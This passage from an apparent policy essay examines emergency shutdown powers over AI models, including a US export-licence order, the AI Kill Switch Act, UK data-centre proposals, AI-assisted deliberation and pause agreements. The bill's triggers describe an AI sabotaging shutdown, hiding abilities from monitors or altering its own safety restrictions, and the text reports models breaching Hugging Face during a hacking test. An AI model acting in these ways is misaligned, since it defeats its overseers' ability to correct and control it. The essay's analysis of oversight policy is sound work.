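If people had agreed on such a score by 12 June, the two sides could have spent that Friday arguing about four specific questions. The score is probably the most useful result of the talks. The safety benefit of the new classifier is less clear, because Anthropic maintains that the behaviour it blocks was harmless. The government can fairly reply that Anthropic made no commitment on the phone but fixed the fault within weeks of the order. Perhaps Anthropic would have fixed it anyway, given Amazon's full report and a few more days.

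The government acted first and examined the arguments later, as the German judges did in the heating-law case. But the judges published their reasons and were not a party to the dispute.

### Licensing without a statute

The executive order of 2 June says that nothing in its section on new models authorizes mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to require Anthropic to get a licence. This didn't strictly conflict with the order, which didn't forbid Commerce to use export law. But an administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would now have to go through the government.

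The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system that Congress never voted for. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch in early July. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it.

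The think tank is on the left and has little trust in this president, but its main worry would apply to any president. If the rules are secret, a government can favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one, and outsiders can't tell. Sacks says the controls had nothing to do with earlier quarrels, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was still fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated them. Published criteria would also have given the government a way to prove its good faith.

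Kessler's testimony supports the view that the framework is voluntary only in name. When a member asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company can refuse an invitation to a review, but few would risk having their main product switched off at once. A single letter to one company may therefore have set the rules for all of them without any debate about those rules.

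### Why a government might need to act first

The critics mostly accept that a government needs some power of this kind. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Amodei had called for such a power days before the letter arrived.

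A simple rule shows why waiting for proof can be a mistake. It is worth switching a model off for a day if

pH > C

where p is the chance that the reported danger is real, H is the extra harm that another day online would do if it is, and C is the harm that a day's shutdown does to users. Suppose H is $5 billion and C is $50 million, to use invented figures. The government should then act if there is more than a 1 percent chance that the report is right. Nobody could hold a proper hearing in the time it takes to reach that level of confidence, and nobody would need to.

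But the same rule also determines when to switch the model back on. If two days of testing bring the chance down to half a percent, each further day offline does more harm than good. A government that can act on weak evidence therefore needs someone who is required to review that evidence almost immediately. H also includes only the harm that attackers couldn't do with another model. If eight other models can do the same thing, H is close to zero, and a shutdown isn't worthwhile even if the report is certainly true. Testers could have checked that within days, perhaps hours, before or after the models went offline.

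C can also be larger than it looks. When Mythos went offline, organisations lost a tool for finding flaws in their software before criminals did. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a reason not to depend on a single supplier. Some foreign customers who draw the same lesson won't come back after the model is restored.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, which would give the government an explicit power to shut down AI systems. It would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices, if the company running the system also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

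These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a proportionate response once a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
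- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

Two of these seem well suited to early warning, because a model can hide its actions or pursue the wrong goal long before it hurts anyone. They might be too broad, since even a trivial act of concealment would count, and only the requirement of a proportionate response would prevent an excessive order.

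The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. They cited the breach as an example of the danger, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not cover the breach. The government could argue that a test is no longer structured once it reaches another company's systems. It would be better to write that rule into the bill than to argue about it during an emergency.

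The bill probably wouldn't have covered Fable either. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing the model, and nobody reported any deaths or large losses. Under the bill, the secretary could act only after an incident, however clear the danger was beforehand. The bill also wouldn't stop the Commerce Department from sending another export letter, so a future government could still use that power when the bill's conditions weren't met.

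A model that a company keeps for its own use also seems to fall outside the bill, because the definition covers only systems that a company offers to others. That is a serious gap if companies keep the most capable models for internal use.

The bill gives companies more ways to object than Anthropic had. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and the secretary would have five days to answer. It could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. But the order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered, and if the secretary didn't answer in time, the company's request would fail. The appeals court took more than five months to rule on the Pentagon's supply-chain label.

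The secretary would have to explain each order in a report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require anyone to publish it. The orders also have no expiry date, so a shutdown, like America's national emergencies, would continue until someone ended it.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, much longer than the 24 hours California allows when lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the larger fine would be about 15 percent of its revenue. For a company that only just qualified, it would be almost fifteen times its daily revenue from the system. The government could also ask a court to enforce an order, which might worry the largest companies more than the fine.

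The bill went to a House committee and has not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Switching off the data centre

British proposals start from the opposite problem, that the government has too little power to act. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, warned that the government lacked the powers it would need in an AI crisis and relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. The report, summarized in Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, proposed giving officials emergency powers to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to their models, according to TIME.

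A government's power to demand information about AI models may matter more than its power to restrict access to them. In June, American officials could turn a model off, but much of what they knew about the danger came from a few phone calls and a report by Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Officials with a legal right to see test results, and staff able to understand them, would be less likely to shut down a harmless model or miss a dangerous one.

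An amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would go further by allowing regulations that let a minister shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The campaign group ControlAI, which worked on the text with Sobel, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that more than ten MPs from different parties support it. The government had not endorsed it when A-Team Insight published *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, has proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

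A data-centre switch could stop an open-weight model running on British machines, which no order to its developer can do. But it can't stop a copy running abroad, and shutting down a whole data centre could also cut off access to a hospital's records or halt a bank's payments. A minister would need to know in advance what else each data centre runs. The owner could challenge an order in the High Court, but the hospital might have spent days without its records before the case was heard.

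The American letter and the three proposals compare as follows. The British ones leave much of the detail to later rules.

| | June 2026 letter | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk that foreign military intelligence might benefit | A covered incident outside structured testing | An AI security or operational emergency | An AI emergency, such as an attack on critical infrastructure |
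| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials | A government minister | Government officials |
| Speed | Immediate, with the models offline in under five hours | Immediate once the secretary finds that an incident has occurred | For regulations to settle | For Parliament to settle |
| Reasons published | No | Report to Congress, with no duty to publish | For regulations to settle | For Parliament to settle |
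| Review | Licence application or lawsuit | Secretary reconsiders within five days of a petition, and an appeals court can review the order | High Court challenge | For Parliament to settle |
| Expiry | None | None | For regulations to settle | For Parliament to settle |

Parliament could fill the gaps in the British proposals before anyone needs to use them. It could, for instance, make a shutdown lapse after a few days unless the minister published reasons and a technical body outside the minister's department confirmed the danger. Members of Congress could add the same conditions to the AI Kill Switch Act. They would also have to apply them to export letters, because otherwise a government in a hurry would avoid the conditions by sending another letter.

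## Can deliberation be made faster, or consequences slower?

A kill switch gives the decision to one official. A parliament or committee that wants to keep the decision can try to deliberate faster or delay the consequences. AI might help it deliberate faster, and stock exchanges and drug regulators have been delaying consequences for decades.

### A mediator that works in seconds

The best-known experiment with AI in deliberation is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues introduced it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It helps a group of up to five people agree on a statement:

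1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of group statements, perhaps 32, that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes. The group then sees the most successful drafts and ranks them itself.
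5. Everyone criticises the winning statement, the system drafts revisions, and the group votes again.

The count compares every pair of drafts, which favours compromises. Suppose two people want to lower the voting age for all elections, two want to keep it at 18, and one wants to lower it only for local elections. If the first four all rank the local option second, it beats each alternative three votes to two, though only one person ranks it first.

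The study had 5,734 participants. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 percent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups ended up less divided than they began. The developers' follow-up essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), adds that the findings held up in a representative sample of the British population. But the people playing the mediators were not professionals, so the AI might not do as well against professional mediators.

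The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. A whole round on one question still took about 15 minutes, because people had to read, write and vote. The time saved is small for five people but would be much larger for a thousand, whose opinions no human mediator could combine in an afternoon. Tessler and colleagues suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, merging the tables' statements in groups of ten, and then merging the ten results. This would produce 111 statements, and residents could check the ones closest to them. Nobody knows yet whether the final statement would be useful, since a text that a thousand people can accept may be very bland.

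### What the machine leaves out

The Habermas Machine is designed to find agreement and doesn't check participants' facts. Its users never talk to one another, which spares them social pressure but gives them little chance to build trust. A useful test would give the system a problem with a correct answer, like the choice of drug that Bowman gave to students. A fact that only one person knows might persuade the group in the criticism round, or it might be left out of the compromise.

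The system seems reasonably fair to minorities. Its first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave minority views somewhat more weight. Ordinary AI summaries may do worse. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites research in which such summaries underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the contributions.

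Critics also object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes a 2025 argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which doesn't say that deliberation should aim at consensus. This matters in a legislature, where an opposition often does its job by refusing to agree. AI may also put people off taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study of 1,850 Germans in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it. They had not seen what the AI could produce, so experience might change their minds.

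### Delegates that argue for you

AI mediation still takes up people's time, whereas an AI delegate would take part in their place. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that works this way. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It then joins debates on its own, writes opinions and ranks proposed statements. The user can correct any of this later.

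By May 2026, 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions. The opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649 (1 means identical). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that agents with little information express the model's own view. A thousand such agents could produce a large majority for something that few of their users had thought about.

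In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 746 people. Each person helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways: by debating with four AI agents, by sending a delegate to debate, and by giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when people joined the debate themselves, 6.9 when they sent a delegate, and 6.1 when the single AI wrote the budget.

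On one questionnaire, delegates closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and people speaking for themselves, which is the study's headline result. On the ten-point scale, they closed only a little over half the gap. Participants rated delegates about as fair as speaking for themselves, but nobody in the experiment debated with other humans. When asked whether they would prefer a delegate or a discussion among people, participants split evenly.

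AI delegates can also give some people more influence than others. In 5,947 simulated debates, an agent moved the final budget closer to its user's wishes if the user had told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Of the five underlying models tested, Claude was the most influential and Mistral the least. A legislature that gave each citizen one delegate would therefore need to standardise the models and limit how much they could write to give everyone an equal say.

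### Government at machine speed

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that delegates also help to regulate. In its example, a company's AI obtains permits for a construction project that displaces many people before they can respond democratically. Delegates that understood what the residents valued could negotiate limits on the project in real time.

To find out what people value, an AI would interview them about what they pay attention to in a hard choice. Other participants would then judge which of two values is wiser in a given situation, and their judgments would form a map called a moral graph. In a trial with a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent thought the process and its result were fair. The delegates would use the map to work out what people would probably want in a new situation.

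Edelman and colleagues accept that agents that only extrapolate from past preferences "lack accountability", and hope that delegates with a better model of people's values could give reasons that others can audit. They leave open how such delegates could stay legitimate when they act too fast for people to oversee them. Their own example has a simpler solution, because a permit office doesn't have to work as fast as the applicant. If the law requires 60 days between an application and a permit, residents have 60 days to deliberate, however quickly the company's AI fills in the forms. Delegates would be more useful where nobody can impose a wait, such as against a cyberattack that is already spreading.

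### What can't be hurried

Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help people find and understand information, but argue that the work of weighing other views "cannot be compressed without sacrificing the preference transformation" that makes deliberation valuable. Preference transformation here means that people change what they want after hearing from others and having to justify themselves.

This is a position paper, and the claim is stronger than the evidence. People who used the Habermas Machine often changed their views within 15 minutes. In the budget experiment, participants changed their allocations by 15.4 percentage points on average after debating and by 13.9 after a delegate had debated for them. But a changed survey answer is not necessarily a considered opinion, and it may not last a week. The claim is more convincing about accepting a loss, because people who have to give something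 up usually want to hear why from somebody who could have decided otherwise.

AI can probably save the most time on paperwork. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 public comments and each takes three minutes to read. One official would need 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks, to read them all. If AI sorted them into 200 distinct arguments, the official could read those in ten hours and spend another week checking a random sample for arguments the AI had missed. AI can also draft amendments, translate testimony and look for mistakes. In a 2022 experiment that Tessler and colleagues cite, people found more flaws in summaries when an AI offered criticisms. In the earlier model, this kind of help would let the committee learn more each day.

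None of this provides the public's consent or makes anyone accountable. When a delegate misstates its user's view, the user, the developer and the body that counted the opinion could each blame the others. Habermolt relies on users to catch mistakes. Each user gets a weekly email about the one action by their agent that another AI judged most likely to misrepresent them. The average agent had submitted about 15 opinions, so many mistakes could go unnoticed. The email may also arrive after a decision is final, too late for a correction to change it.

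The body that adopts a result should be responsible for it, including for the work of any AI delegate it relied on, because voters or a court can hold that body to account. The developer should in turn be responsible to that body for a faulty product. Under this rule, delegates could advise a committee but not cast its votes. Using delegates to speed up deliberation suits technical rules and large consultations, where staff spend most of the time reading and drafting. It suits a dispute over pensions or abortion much less, because the delay there comes mainly from disagreement.

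### Fifteen minutes without trading

A market circuit breaker stops trading when prices fall too far. American exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the Dow Jones index lost almost 23 percent in one day in October 1987. China introduced its own on 4 January 2016.

| Fall since the previous day's close | United States (S&P 500 index) | China, January 2016 (CSI 300 index) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Trading continues | 15-minute halt |
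| 7 percent | 15-minute halt | Market closes for the day |
| 13 percent | 15-minute halt | Already closed |
| 20 percent | Market closes for the day | Already closed |

(The American 15-minute halts apply only until 3:25 p.m.)

China's rule closed the market on its first day. On 7 January it did so again, after less than 15 minutes of trading, and regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four days. Only two percentage points separated the drop that halted trading from the drop that closed the market, so anyone who feared being locked in had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. Economists call this a magnet effect, because the threshold attracts the price. The rule probably wasn't the only cause of the selling, since investors were also worried about a falling currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

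The American version has a better record. It halted trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid spread, and the index never fell to the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But the group was judging its own industry's rules, and on three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows with a mathematical model that a breaker can make prices more volatile near the threshold and so make a halt more likely.

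Circuit breakers suit decisions that people make badly in a panic and can make better after a short wait. They are also easy to reverse, because trading resumes after the pause. Regulators approve the thresholds in advance, so someone is accountable if they are wrong. A similar rule could pause an AI system's purchases or messages when they suddenly multiply. A threshold for halting AI development would be riskier. If companies knew that a certain test score would stop all training, those just below it might rush to finish their models before the halt.

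### A hundred patients, then five hundred

A regulator can also let the consequences of a decision grow in steps. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without the patient seeing a doctor. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review).

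A run of patients without a serious error limits how high the true rate of such errors could plausibly be. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no serious errors in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 100 patients without one, Utah could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 3 percent, and after 500, below 0.6 percent. This assumes that the doctors notice every error and that later patients resemble the early ones.

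Counting patients can fail as a safeguard when AI works quickly, because a popular service might treat 500 people in a few days, before a slow side effect had time to appear. A minimum period for each stage would prevent that. The state also needs a rule for tightening the checks again if errors turn up. In the first stage it is easy to find the doctor who approved a bad prescription, but the state should also say who is responsible for one that no doctor saw.

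Staged permission gives a regulator much of the benefit of extra deliberation, because the regulator can correct a decision while it affects few people. It suits products that a company can supply to a few users and then withdraw, which includes most AI services. It can't work for open weights, because nobody can recall them after release.

### An agreement to slow down

Frontier AI companies could give legislatures more time by developing their models more slowly. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow development (Fortune, 2026). Each company fears losing its place if it slows down alone, so the companies' own pauses have been short. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma,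 in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each gains by cheating whatever the other does.

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, claiming that this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers object to rivals slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

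Public replies to an essay may not amount to an agreement, but a pause that worked would be easier to challenge under antitrust law, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. But they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles. Rivals can trust a pause only if it has clear terms, inspections and penalties for cheating, and each of these is also evidence of an agreement. Safety may not be a defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

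Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that some senators tried to add an exemption to a defence bill. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

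Antitrust experts are wary too. Most who answered the question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a letter on whether the Justice Department would challenge a particular plan. One cited industries' long history of using safety as a cover for agreements that hurt competition. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) instead supports a bill to protect cooperation on AI security risks.

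Guidance might be enough for sharing test results, but it seems too weak for a pause. Felstead notes that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy, and private plaintiffs can claim triple damages. Favorable federal guidance would not have stopped the four subscribers. If Congress ordered developers to stop at a stated capability, obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. A better reason to prefer a law is that it would make elected politicians responsible for the pause.

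### If rivals abroad keep going

Neither a waiver nor an American law binds a company in China. Felstead quotes Anthropic, which says a credible pause requires leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have too. Otherwise, the least cautious developers may catch up.

How serious this is depends on the length of the pause. If American companies have the three-month lead that Raschka estimated, they would keep most of it after stopping for two weeks. If they stopped for six months and Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would be gone halfway through. The loss might be smaller because American companies have stronger models they haven't released, and because Chinese developers may progress more slowly without new American models to learn from. It would be unwise to rely on either during a long pause, so governments would have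 to negotiate such a pause with China and find a way to inspect data centres.

Legislators would also have to use the time a pause gave them. Germany's parliament had two extra months to consider its heating law and passed the same text. A pause would be easier to justify if it came with a date for a vote and a list of what members needed to learn before it. Even then, it makes sense only for a decision that no smaller delay can protect, such as whether to let AI systems design their successors without human control. For a new medical service or a construction permit, a regulator can make one applicant wait.
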